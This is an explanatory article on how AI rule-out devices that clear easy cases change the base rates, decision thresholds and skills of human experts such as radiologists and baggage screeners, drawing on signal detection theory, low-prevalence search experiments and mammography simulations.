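# How Routing Easy Cases to AI Changes Experts' Case Mix, Base Rates and Skills

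## What changes for an expert when an AI takes the easy cases

In routing, which computer scientists usually call deferral, an AI system decides some cases alone and passes the others to a human expert. It suits high-volume work in which most cases are unremarkable, such as cancer screening, baggage checks or moderating online posts. Experts are scarce, and easy cases fill most of their day. Once an AI takes those cases, the experts have a different job from the one they trained for, and they may come to do it differently.

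In breast screening, for example, an AI might score 1,000 mammograms, 7 of which contain a cancer, and clear the 600 with the lowest scores so that no radiologist reads them. Those 600 contain 0.2 cancers on average, or one cancer in every five such batches. The radiologist reads the other 400, which contain the remaining 6.8 cancers. This cuts the reading load by 60% and raises the base rate (also called prevalence), the share of cases in a stream that are truly positive, from 0.7% to 1.7%. The radiologist now encounters one cancer in about 59 exams, compared with one in about 143 before.

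The radiologist still reads nearly all the exams with cancer, but the number of healthy exams falls from 993 to about 393. If the clinic fills the freed hours with retained exams from other sites, the radiologist again reads 1,000 exams, including 17 with cancer. Routing can therefore leave an expert with less work, or with the same amount of work but far more positives.

The figures are invented, but their size is realistic. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, ran the open-source model Mirai on 114,229 archived mammograms. A cut-off that removed 61% of the exams raised the base rate of cancer from 0.76% in the full archive to 1.6% in the remaining exams. Mirai was much less reliable than the imaginary AI, since the exams it removed contained 150 of the archive's 864 cancers. Use of the arrangement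 has also begun in live screening, as the radiology news site AuntMinnie reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

### The threshold and the ability to tell cases apart

Psychologists and statisticians developed signal detection theory in the early 1950s. It separates two things that a simple accuracy score combines. Heeger explains the theory in *Signal Detection Theory*, a set of lecture notes from New York University, using the example of a radiologist looking for a tumour. Every scan produces some level of suspicion in the radiologist. Scans with a tumour usually produce more suspicion than healthy ones, but the level varies within both groups because images contain smudges and odd-looking harmless tissue, and because the nervous system is itself noisy.

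On a graph with suspicion along the bottom and frequency up the side, the healthy scans form a bell curve on the left and the scans with tumours form another on the right, with some overlap in the middle. The radiologist has to draw a vertical line somewhere and recall (call back for further tests) every woman whose scan falls to the right of it. That line is the decision threshold, the amount of evidence a person needs before calling a case positive.

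Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reader calls positive, shown on the graph as the part of the tumour curve to the right of the line. Specificity is the share of healthy women that the reader calls negative, shown as the part of the healthy curve to the left of the line. A liberal reader puts the line further left than a conservative one, and so catches more cancers but recalls more healthy women. As long as the curves overlap, no position of the line prevents both missed cancers and false alarms. Heeger points out that two doctors with equal training can disagree about the same scan because one worries more about missing a tumour and the other about an unnecessary operation.

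Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", measures how well a person can tell positives from negatives wherever the line sits. It equals the distance between the peaks of the two curves divided by their spread. Training can raise it, and moving the line leaves it alone. To estimate it, a researcher converts the hit rate (the sensitivity) and the false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity) into positions on a standard bell curve and subtracts:

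d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

*Signal Detection Theory*, an encyclopedia entry (Wixted, 2026), shows why it matters to separate how well people tell cases apart from how readily they give one answer. In its example, two people take a memory test in which they say whether they have seen each face before. One is right about 84% of the old faces and 84% of the new ones. The other is right about 98% of the old faces and only 50% of the new ones. Both distinguish old faces from new ones about equally well, with a d′ of about 2.0, but the second person is more willing to say "old". Their average scores, 84% and 74%, make the second person's memory seem worse.

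### Harder cases, a moved threshold and weaker skill

The two curves depend on the expert's case mix, which is the make-up of the caseload by difficulty and type, as much as on the expert. Most of the confusion about routing comes from this. If an AI takes the most obviously healthy exams, it cuts off the left side of the healthy curve, and a larger share of the remaining healthy exams overlaps with the cancers. The reader's scores can then fall even though the reader has not changed.

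A test's measured accuracy depends on the mix of people tested, which medical statisticians call the spectrum effect. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that people close to a test's cut-off are most likely to get a wrong result, so sensitivity and specificity depend on how many of them are in the sample. For example, a pregnancy test would look more accurate in an antenatal clinic, where most women are either definitely pregnant or very likely not, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks of pregnancy. Routing easy cases to AI leaves a radiologist with a smaller share of clear-cut cases, as in the wider community.

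After routing, an expert's results can therefore change because the cases get harder, the expert's threshold moves, or the expert's skill weakens. The table shows each effect separately for a hypothetical radiologist who starts with a d′ of 2.5.

| What changed | Exams in the audit | Sensitivity | Specificity | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | all 1,000 | 84% | 93% | 2.5 |
| Harder cases only | the 400 retained | 87% | 83% | 2.1 |
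| Lower threshold only | all 1,000 | 93% | 84% | 2.5 |
| Weaker skill only | all 1,000 | 77% | 89% | 2.0 |

The row for harder cases shows what happens if the radiologist makes the same decision on every exam as before. Out of 1,000 exams, the radiologist recalls about 72 women, 6 with cancer and 66 without. If the AI clears 600 exams, all of which the radiologist would have cleared anyway, the same 72 recalls now come out of 400 exams. The recall rate rises from 7% to 18%, and specificity drops by ten percentage points. A manager who compared this year's figures with last year's would probably conclude that the radiologist had become quicker to recall women, although the recalled women are the same. Even d′ falls, so a lower d′ on retained cases does not prove that the radiologist has lost skill.

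That is the extreme case. The size of the drop depends on whether the AI and the radiologist find the same healthy exams difficult. If their scores on healthy women were independent, the AI would remove false alarms in proportion to the healthy exams it removed, and specificity among the retained exams would stay at 93%. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that the combination of AI and radiologist performs better the less their scores correlate on healthy patients and the more they correlate on diseased ones. An exam that is easy for the AI may not be easy for a person, so their agreement has to be measured for each pairing.

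When a reader's threshold moves, sensitivity and specificity change in opposite directions and d′ stays the same. A reader who recalls women more readily when cancer is more common among the exams may be reasoning correctly. Suppose a certain shadow is ten times as common in cancers as in healthy breasts. At a base rate of 0.7%, a woman with that shadow has a 6.6% chance of cancer. At 1.7%, her chance is 14.7%, provided the shadow distinguishes cancers from healthy breasts as well in the retained exams as it did before.

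Weaker skill brings the curves closer together. In the table, this increases both kinds of error, so sensitivity and specificity both fall. A reader who also shifts the threshold could lose only sensitivity or only specificity, so an auditor needs both numbers.

In a real clinic, an expert's case mix, threshold and skill may all change at once, and a simple before-and-after comparison combines their effects. An auditor can make a better comparison by running the AI on exams from before routing began, selecting those it would have left for the expert, and using the original readings of those exams as the baseline. The case mix is then roughly the same before and after. If sensitivity is now higher than this baseline and specificity is lower, the expert's threshold has probably moved. If both are lower, a loss of skill is the more likely explanation.

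An audit of retained cases can still miss a loss of skill. A radiologist who reads 5,000 retained exams in a year sees only about 85 cancers, so the estimate of their sensitivity has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. A fall from 84% to 77% would be hard to distinguish from chance. Skill decay, the loss of a skill through lack of use, would most plausibly affect the routine cases that the expert no longer sees, and the audit includes none of those. The loss would show only when the expert had to decide routine cases because the AI was wrong or out of service. To find it sooner, the clinic would have to slip some of the exams that the AI had cleared back into the radiologist's queue.

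### Whether positives become common or rare

In the mammography stream the base rate went up. It can also go down, and a short formula tells which. Odds here means positives divided by negatives:

odds after routing = odds before routing × (share of positives passed on ÷ share of negatives passed on)

The imaginary AI passes on 97% of the cancers and 40% of the healthy exams, so the odds that an exam reaching the expert shows cancer rise by a factor of about 2.5. Any AI that keeps a larger share of the negatives than of the positives will raise the base rate for the expert. A rule-out device does this by design, because it declares some cases negative, so that no human reads them, and never declares a case positive.

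Other designs remove cases from both ends of the AI's score range. In one that Mastrianni and colleagues describe, the AI clears patients it scores as confidently negative and automatically calls back those it scores as confidently positive. Suppose the AI in the example also sends the 20 highest-scoring women straight to further tests, and 5 of them have cancer. The radiologist now reads 380 exams with 1.8 cancers. The base rate is 0.47%, lower than the 0.7% before the AI removed any cases, and the remaining cancers are presumably hard to see.

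*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026), a paper on deferral algorithms, describes a hypothetical airport where an AI correctly refers the bags it is unsure about to a human screener. Most of these bags contain pointed objects that turn out to be harmless. The screener learns to treat such objects as safe, and then lets through a similar one that is dangerous.

The expert's new case mix also depends on the starting population and the share of cases the AI takes. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of AI systems that sort out normal chest X-rays. The AI's share of the images ranged from 15% to 99.8%, and the populations ranged from visa applicants to hospital inpatients. In the visa screening, about 1.5% of all images were abnormal, compared with about 5% of those left for a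 person to read. In the study where the AI took 99.8% of the images, nearly all the rest were abnormal. Experts can therefore be left with very different jobs, and findings about people who search for rare targets may not apply to those who see mostly abnormal cases.

### The consistent-behaviour assumption

Most published estimates of what routing would achieve come from simulations on old data. Researchers run the AI on images that radiologists have already read, mark the low-scoring ones as cleared, and keep the original readings for the rest. This method assumes that experts would judge the remaining cases exactly as they did when the easy cases were included. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) call this an "assumption of consistent behavior" in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*.

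The assumption that no reading changes partly determines the result. Under it, an AI that only clears cases can remove the radiologist's correct cancer detections and false alarms, but can't add to either. So, as Fan and colleagues observe, the simulated sensitivity can't be higher than the radiologist's, and the simulated specificity can't be lower, for any AI and any radiologist. The calculation leaves out any effect of routing on how the radiologist reads.

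Computer scientists who design deferral algorithms build in much the same idea. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes the standard rule before modifying it. Under that rule, the AI passes a case to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the AI to be right about it. The expert's chance of being right depends only on the case, not on what else was in the queue that morning or how long ago the expert last saw a routine case. Most earlier work, according to the paper, treats the expert's reliability as fixed. This makes the rule somewhat circular, because the designer uses a measurement of the expert's skill to choose which cases the expert will see, and that choice changes the conditions under which the measurement was accurate.

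Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists may find more of the cancers in the exams an AI leaves for them, because they have fewer exams to read, more of those exams are positive, and they know that the AI has already picked them out. For the same reasons, they may recall more healthy women. Bernstein and colleagues say it is unknown how many extra cancers radiologists would find, and their simulations test values from 10% to 70% of the cancers that radiologists had previously missed.

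Experts' readings from before the routing began cannot settle how their work changes when an AI takes the easy cases. That question requires evidence from people whose work did change: baggage searchers whose targets became rare or common, radiologists with a list full of cancers, pilots who had left much of the flying to the autopilot, and colonoscopists who went back to working without their AI.

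## Baggage X-ray searches: rare targets, common targets and feedback

Psychologists can isolate the effect of a base rate by showing volunteers hundreds of images, asking whether each one contains a target, and varying only the share that do. The images come from the same pool at every base rate, so harder cases cannot explain a change in the results. Many of these experiments use pictures of luggage because airport screeners look for weapons that are almost never there.

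Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner began the current line of work in 2005 with a paper in *Nature*. Their volunteers searched for a target object in crowded pictures somewhat like those on a baggage screener's monitor. *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) reports that these volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this tendency to miss rare targets more often the low-prevalence effect.

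In 2007 Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for guns and knives in simulated X-rays of bags. When the share of bags with a weapon went from 50% to 2%, the miss rate rose considerably and the false alarm rate fell. A loss of skill would have increased both. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, describe the main change as a more conservative decision threshold.

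Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) then ran a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. According to their summary, which the security technologist Schneier (2010) quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, the searchers' threshold moved in the opposite direction from when targets were rare, and they raised more false alarms. Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to the job of an expert who sees mostly positives, like the reader in the chest X-ray study where an AI took 99.8% of the images. In a second experiment, the share of bags with a target changed gradually between 100% and zero, and the searchers' threshold followed it.

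Other groups have replicated the finding for rare targets many times. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a low base rate (1% to 30%, but mostly 2% to 5%) and a medium one (40% to 60%). On average, the threshold was 1.8 standard deviations more conservative at the low base rate, while d′ did not differ reliably. The true average may be smaller, because small experiments tended to report the largest shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and because more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons lacked the data needed for inclusion. Researchers have done much less work on very common targets, so the evidence is weaker for experts whose cases are mostly positive.

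### Deciding what an object is, and when to stop looking

Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that the base rate affects two decisions in a search. A searcher looks at the objects in a bag one at a time and uses a decision threshold to judge whether each is a weapon. If they have found nothing so far, they also decide whether to look at another object or give up and answer "absent", and the point at which they give up is the quitting threshold. When weapons are rare, searchers need more evidence before calling an object a weapon, and they give up sooner.

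Both changes cause misses. A searcher with a conservative decision threshold looks at the knife but takes it for a pen, while one who gives up early never looks at it. More training in recognising knives might help the first searcher but would not help the second.

In the 98% experiment, searchers did not speed up when they kept answering "present", which helped to rule out the simpler explanation that people answer quickly and carelessly whenever they repeat the same answer. They did search the rare bags without a target for longer before answering "absent". They may also have guessed, since a person who finds nothing in a bag after a long run of bags with weapons has some reason to answer "present" anyway.

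Eye-tracking supports the idea that people learn from experience when to quit a search. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* (2022) reports experiments in which a target was secretly added to the picture some seconds after the search began. When targets appeared after two seconds rather than four, people looked at fewer objects before giving up on pictures that had no target. In one experiment, the two-second group answered "absent" over three seconds, or 25%, sooner than people who saw ordinary pictures. People seem to learn how long to search from the targets they find. If an AI took the obvious positives as well as the obvious negatives, the remaining targets would take longer to find, and this evidence suggests that experts would learn to search for longer.

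Many models of choice describe the decision threshold in more detail, with a person gathering evidence about an object until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "not a target". *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) describes people as starting closer to the "target" boundary when targets are common, so they need less evidence to reach it.

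### Are the misses just hasty key presses?

Fleck and Mitroff, then at Duke University, suspected that volunteers saw many of the targets they failed to report but pressed the wrong key. They asked 20 young adults to look for a tool among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Each person judged 1,400 pictures in three blocks. A tool appeared in 50% of the pictures in one block, 10% in another and 2% in the longest. Half the volunteers could reverse their last answer by pressing an extra key during the next picture.

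Volunteers without the extra key missed 10% of the tools in the block where tools were most common and 31% in the block where they were rarest. A second group, which had the key, missed 4% and 10%. Before corrections, the second group had missed 27% in the rarest block, about as many as the first group. They used the key almost entirely to take back a wrong "absent". After hundreds of pictures without a tool, people had evidently got into the habit of pressing "absent" and could not always stop themselves in time.

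Fleck and Mitroff's data are too limited to support their conclusion that rarity has no effect on errors when people can correct themselves. Only ten people had the extra key for corrections, and each saw just 20 tools in the rarest block. Their miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% when tools were rare, and in so small a group a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

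Wolfe's group first replied by punishing overly fast answers with "speeding tickets". People slowed down but still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that watching one's own speed is a second task, and that the delay may have been too short to break the habit. In a second reply, Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) let people correct their answers during searches, and reported in their title that even then "some types of rare targets are frequently missed".

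A later experiment on road hazards gives a clearer answer. Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022), in *Taking prevalence effects on the road*, showed licensed drivers dashboard videos lasting a third of a second and asked whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian in the road or a car braking suddenly. Each driver did one session in which half the clips had a hazard and another in which 4% did. Four groups of 16 drivers did slightly different versions. The last column of the table gives the change in c, the usual measure of where the threshold sits:

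c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A value of zero means no leaning towards either answer, and a higher value means a more conservative threshold.

| Version of the task | Missed at 50% | Missed at 4% | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Correct" or "incorrect" after every clip | 18.2% | 39.7% | +0.75 |
| The same, with a chance to correct each answer | 18.0% | 34.1% | +0.66 |
| A message only after a missed hazard | 16.1% | 25.6% | +0.40 |
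| No message after any clip | 23.6% | 26.6% | +0.13 (not significant) |

The chance to correct an answer made little difference, so wrong key presses cannot explain most of these misses. Early quitting cannot explain them either, because every clip ended after a third of a second whatever the driver did. The remaining explanation is the decision threshold. Hasty key presses probably matter most in fast, repetitive work with targets that are obvious once seen. Fleck and Mitroff note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, while baggage screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag.

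A more conservative threshold makes sense for rare targets if the aim is to make as few errors as possible. In the first version of the task, each driver saw 500 clips at the low base rate, 20 of them with a hazard. The average driver missed about 8 hazards and raised about 7 false alarms. With the error rates from the 50% session, the same driver would have missed only about 4 hazards but raised about 41 false alarms. The shift therefore cut total errors by two-thirds but doubled missed hazards. That makes it a poor choice on the road or at an airport, where a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm.

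In a fifth experiment, Kosovicheva and colleagues told half the drivers that people tend to miss rare events and asked them to look out for the hazards. The warning made no significant difference. Across both groups, drivers missed 37% of hazards when hazards appeared in 10% of the clips and 57% when they appeared in 1%.

### When rarity widens the category

Rarity can also push people's judgements the other way. Levari and colleagues (2018) showed participants a long series of dots, one at a time, ranging in colour from blue to purple, and asked whether each was blue. The share of dots from the blue half of the range fell gradually from 50% to 6%. As blue dots became rare, participants began to call more of the ambiguous ones blue. The same happened when participants looked for threatening faces and for unethical research proposals. Levari and colleagues called this tendency to widen a category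 as its members become rare prevalence-induced concept change. A screener who behaved this way would begin to stop bags for nail files as knives became rare.

Lyu and colleagues, including Levari, looked into why the two lines of research disagreed. They noticed that Levari's participants never learned whether their answers were right. People doing such a task can track how often they say "yes" and, if someone tells them the right answers, they can also track their mistakes. When targets become rare, these two records suggest opposite corrections.

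A screener who gets 10% of targets and 10% of non-targets wrong will make 50 misses and 50 false alarms in 1,000 images with 500 targets. If only 100 of the images have targets, the same screener will make 10 misses and 90 false alarms. With feedback, screeners learn that nearly all their mistakes are false alarms, and they become less willing to report a target. Without feedback, they notice only that they rarely report one. They may suspect that they have become too reluctant and start reporting targets in borderline cases.

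To test this, Lyu and colleagues ran the dot task online with and without feedback. The share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% after the first 200 trials, without warning. At the low base rate, the 51 people in the analysis became less likely to call a dot of a given colour blue when they got feedback, and more likely when they did not. d′ stayed much the same in both conditions. With feedback, people also rejected some of the bluest dots, which a shift in threshold alone does not easily explain. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may also have traded accuracy for speed.

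A second experiment, with 48 people and shapes ranging from bumpy to rounded, gave the same result with feedback. Without feedback, the category widened only for people who had not yet done the task with feedback. The others seemed to keep the strict threshold they had just learned.

Cox (2026) tested the idea in visual search in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, presented at the Vision Sciences Society's meeting in May. Participants looked for a letter T among Ls, in blocks where 80% or 20% of the displays contained one. The 106 people who got feedback after every answer missed more Ts when they were rare, and stopped searching sooner on displays without one. The 98 people who got no feedback showed no reliable change in misses or search times, but they raised more false alarms when Ts were rare. Prevalence-induced concept change predicts the extra false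 alarms, but a lower threshold for reporting a T should also have reduced misses, so the results fit it only partly.

In most other search tasks, removing feedback has weakened or eliminated the low-prevalence effect but has not reversed it, as with the drivers who got no messages. In a study of white blood cells that Caruso and colleagues describe, both experts and novices became more conservative about rare cancerous cells when they had feedback, and neither group shifted significantly without it. Lyu and colleagues mention the same result for fingerprint examiners. Professional experience does not seem to protect people from the effect, since radiologists and airport security officers in the pooled data shifted about as much as novices.

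Feedback cannot be the whole explanation. Caruso and colleagues found an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations overall. Answer-by-answer feedback enlarged the shift by about one standard deviation, which implies a considerable shift without feedback. Fleck and Mitroff gave their volunteers no feedback, yet the volunteers missed tools three times as often when tools were rare. They had been told before each set of pictures whether tools would be frequent. But Kosovicheva's drivers also knew that hazards would be rare, and without feedback this knowledge hardly affected them. Nobody has yet explained why being told the base rate seems to be enough in some tasks and not in others.

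### From rarer targets to more common ones

Most of these experiments compare a rare target with one that appears half the time. A rule-out device also raises the base rate, but usually by much less. The imaginary AI in the mammography example multiplies the odds that an exam shows cancer by about 2.5. Going from 4% to 50% multiplies the odds by 24, and going from 1% to 10% by 11. If people respond to the odds, a radiologist's threshold should move in the same direction as in the 98% experiment, but only slightly.

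The direction of the change in prevalence may matter too. In the experiment with 1% and 10% hazards, drivers who started with the more common hazards changed their c by 0.63 between sessions, while those who started with the rarer ones changed it by 0.26. People who had got used to rare hazards were apparently slow to adjust when hazards became more common. This is weak evidence at best, because the groups were small and the order of the sessions made no significant difference in the other four experiments.

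Experts seldom get feedback after every case. Lyu and colleagues point out that if someone knew the right answer at once, there would be no need for the expert. Caruso and colleagues think that laboratory experiments with constant feedback may therefore exaggerate the low-prevalence effect in real workplaces. Lyu's account also allows experts who get no feedback after routing begins to shift in the unexpected direction. If they find more positives than before and do not know that the base rate has risen, they might suspect themselves of overcalling and become stricter. Telling experts what share of the retained cases is positive would be an easy precaution, though the drivers' results suggest that it may not be enough.

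### Practice bursts and fictional weapons

Researchers and airports have tried to use the same effects to make screeners catch more weapons. In 2013 Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues tested newly trained airport screeners on X-rays of five sets of bags. Guns, knives and bombs were common in the fourth set and rare in the other four. The screeners found threats more reliably in the fourth set. Scientific American reported in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the improvement carried over to the fifth.

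The magazine described this as sharper perception. Caruso and colleagues attribute it to a more liberal threshold, so the screeners should also have stopped more harmless bags. The method depends on when screeners get feedback. They got it during the short burst of common threats but not during the long stretches of rare ones, so they learned to expect more weapons than there were.

Such expectations can persist after the mix of cases changes. In *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022), 803 people judged photographs of skin marks as melanoma or harmless moles, in blocks of 80. Each block had a base rate of 50% or 20%, with or without feedback, and the effects of both carried over into the next block. A radiologist who had spent months reading a list with a high cancer rate might likewise recall too many women at first if the AI broke down and the radiologist had to read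 every case again.

Many airports use a more permanent method, threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a fictional weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. The system records a hit if the screener raises the alarm within a set time and a miss otherwise, and it shows a message in both cases. The screener also gets a message after raising an alarm on a bag without an inserted picture, but not after correctly passing an ordinary bag. The lack of feedback on correct passes may be an advantage. Caruso and colleagues suspect that people become conservative largely because feedback keeps confirming their correct "absent" answers, and the drivers who were told only about their misses shifted about half as far as those who were told about every answer.

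Threat image projection also records each screener's sensitivity. Its record of false alarms is less reliable, because a bag stopped without a projected threat may really contain something suspicious. Some systems for checked luggage solve this by also inserting X-rays of bags known to be harmless. A clinic could do much the same by returning AI-cleared exams to a radiologist's queue. These records have to be kept, however. The US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Transportation Security Administration collect complete data on its assessments of X-ray operators and analyse them nationally, and the agency agreed (GAO, 2016).

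Attempts to bring these methods into medicine have had mixed results. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) describes laboratory tests of a protocol with catch trials, which are cases inserted to keep readers alert. Compared with the Australian practice of having two people read each mammogram, the catch trials moved the threshold but did not improve d′. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025) gave people in a mammogram-reading task exaggerated reports of their misses, which made them too liberal, according to Caruso and colleagues. Inserted cases also add to the workload that routing is supposed to reduce. *Can Radiologists Learn from Airport Baggage Screening* found that fictional patients were unpopular with academic radiologists.

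Raising the overall base rate may do little to help experts find particular kinds of target that stay rare. Mitroff and Biggs analysed a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of which each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science reported in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* that players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Mitroff pointed out that a given sign of cancer can be ten times as rare as cancer itself. An AI could therefore leave an expert with many positives but hardly any examples of some dangerous type.

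### Checked luggage, where a machine goes first

Airport screening of checked luggage already resembles a rule-out device. A machine scans each bag for explosives, and people handle the bags that set off its alarm. The National Research Council's *Quantifying the Risk of False Alarms with Airport Screening of Checked Baggage* describes the false-alarm rate as high and notes that staff must inspect every flagged bag by hand, which adds a great deal to the cost.

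Machine screening raises the proportion of bombs among the bags inspectors receive, but that proportion remains tiny. Suppose the machine raises an alarm for every bomb and for 30% of harmless bags. This multiplies the odds that a bag sent to the inspectors contains a bomb by about 3.3. If one bag in ten million contains a bomb, then about one in three million of the bags that reach the inspectors does. They have far fewer bags to search, but practically every alarm they investigate is false, and they find this out each time they open a bag. The laboratory experiments found the strongest shift towards "absent" when targets were rare and feedback was immediate. They did not test searching bags by hand, which is a different task from judging X-rays, but having a machine go first does not by itself prevent the low-prevalence effect.

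## Mammography rule-out devices: where the reader's threshold should sit

Cancer is far more common in mammograms than bombs are in suitcases, and a rule-out device makes it even more common among the exams that reach a radiologist. The baggage experiments suggest that this will make radiologists somewhat more willing to recall women. Whether that change is right depends on how much the AI detects that the radiologist does not.

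*Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the Berlin company Vara had won European Union clearance to sell an AI that reports clearly normal mammograms with no radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads each of the remaining exams. The certificate covers organised screening programmes but not women with symptoms. Vara's headline study tested a different way of using the software.

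The US regulation for radiological triage software covers programs that help a radiologist decide what to read first. According to the text reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, such a program "does not remove cases from a reading queue". Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) have studied how to evaluate devices that do remove cases, mainly in the papers by Fan and colleagues and Mastrianni and colleagues.

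### Simulations that reuse old readings

*Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification* (Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues, 2019) reports an early simulation that relied on the consistent-behaviour assumption. It used about 2,650 mammograms that 101 radiologists had rated for suspicion in nine earlier experiments. An AI scored each exam from 1 to 10, and the researchers treated every exam at or below a chosen score as cleared. Clearing scores of 5 and under removed 47% of all exams and 7% of those with cancer, while clearing only scores of 1 and 2 removed 17% and 1%.

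Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledged that they had assumed "invariance in human behavior", and that a higher base rate might in practice make radiologists more sensitive. About a quarter of the exams in their data contained cancer, so the original readers had already been working at a base rate far above that of any screening clinic, whether or not the clinic uses AI.

Yala, Schuster and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms*, ran the same kind of simulation on 26,540 screening exams, of which 0.7% contained cancer. When the model cleared 19% of the exams, sensitivity went from 90.6% to 90.1% and specificity from 93.5% to 94.2%. In *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022), a rule-out device raised specificity from 88.8% to 90.2% in one dataset while sensitivity stayed at 97.6%.

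Higher specificity in such a simulation is poor evidence that an AI works well, because clearing exams can remove false recalls but never add them. Clearing 60% of Yala's exams at random would remove 60% of the false recalls and raise specificity to 97.4%. The real AI, when set to clear the same share, reached only 96.6%. Its advantage was in sensitivity, which would have fallen from 90.6% to about 36% with random clearing but fell to 78.5% with the AI. That is still a large drop. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes the same problem in other triage studies, where a sizable cut in workload might reduce sensitivity by an unacceptable amount.

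### The same readings, counted in different ways

A simulation gives results for the whole workflow, counting every exam the AI clears as a negative reading. An audit of only the radiologist's own readings gives quite different results. Data from Bernstein and colleagues show this difference at the cut-off where the AI model Mirai cleared 61% of the exams.

| Exams and readings counted | Sensitivity | Specificity |
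|---|---|---|
| All exams, no AI | 82.9% | 91.9% |
| All exams, with 61% cleared by the AI | 72.1% | 95.9% |
| Retained exams only | 87.3% | 89.4% |

Across the whole workflow, sensitivity falls and specificity rises. Among the retained exams the reverse happens, and d′ hardly changes (2.35 before, 2.39 after). This looks like a more liberal threshold, but the table uses the radiologists' original readings throughout. Sensitivity rises among the retained exams because the cancers that Mirai cleared were hard for people too. Radiologists had missed 38% of those, compared with 13% of the cancers in the retained exams.

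The apparent drop in specificity depends on how many false recalls the AI removes. At Yala's specificity of 93.5%, a radiologist who reads all 1,000 exams in the imaginary stream recalls 64.5 of the 993 healthy women. Suppose the AI clears 600 exams, which include only a tenth of those false recalls. The other 58 come from the remaining 393 healthy women, so specificity among the retained exams drops to about 85% even though the radiologist reads the same way as before.

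A tenth is a pessimistic estimate of the share of false recalls removed when AI clears so many exams. Yala's AI and Mirai each removed about half the false recalls when they cleared about 60% of the exams. Removing half in the imaginary stream would put specificity at about 91%.

### How many false recalls is a cancer worth?

If a device always lowers one measure and raises the other, somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Fan and colleagues first considered predictive values, which are the share of recalled women who have cancer and the share of cleared women who do not. A workflow that improved both would be better. But in a simulation the first always improves if the AI does better than guessing, and calculating the second requires knowing which of the women who weren't recalled had cancer, which screening programmes seldom know.

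Their other measure, expected utility, adds up the value of every outcome. It requires a relative utility, which is the benefit of finding a cancer rather than missing it, divided by the benefit of clearing a healthy woman rather than recalling her. Fan and colleagues used 162 for US screening. At that value, a rule-out device is worthwhile if it avoids more than 162 false recalls for each cancer it causes radiologists to miss, leaving aside the reading time it saves.

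When Yala's AI cleared 19% of the exams, it avoided about 200 false recalls for each additional cancer missed. That is slightly better than no AI, though the difference could easily be due to chance. When it cleared 60%, it avoided only about 36. Fan and colleagues found no significant loss of utility until the AI cleared more than 30% of the exams, and they suggest that the reading time saved might make up for a small loss.

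They also examined a Norwegian simulation by Larsen and colleagues, using a relative utility of 111 for European double reading. Clearing 70% of the exams avoided about 24 false recalls for each additional cancer missed. Clearing 70% scored lower than using no AI, and so did clearing only 30%.

Abbey and colleagues derived the figure of 162 from the thresholds US radiologists had used in a large study, assuming that experienced radiologists already set them in the best place. They did not ask patients or doctors what a missed cancer is worth, and different statistical models gave them different answers. Because the method assumes the existing thresholds were right, it cannot be used to judge whether radiologists recalled too many women before the AI arrived, but it can be used to work out what the same priorities would require of them afterwards. Bernstein and colleagues object that relative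 utilities are hard to define and hard to justify, economically or ethically.

The best threshold follows from the relative utility and the base rate. To find it, Fan and colleagues use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every threshold a reader might adopt. The curve is steep at the strict end, where relaxing the threshold a little finds many more cancers and recalls few more healthy women. It flattens as the threshold becomes more liberal. A reader should go on relaxing the threshold until the slope of the curve has fallen to this value:

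slope = ((1 − base rate) / base rate) / relative utility

The stream of 1,000 exams has about 142 healthy women for each woman with cancer, and dividing 142 by 162 gives a slope of about 0.88. Among the 400 retained exams, the ratio is only 58 to 1, so the slope is about 0.36. It therefore seems that the radiologist should use a much more liberal threshold.

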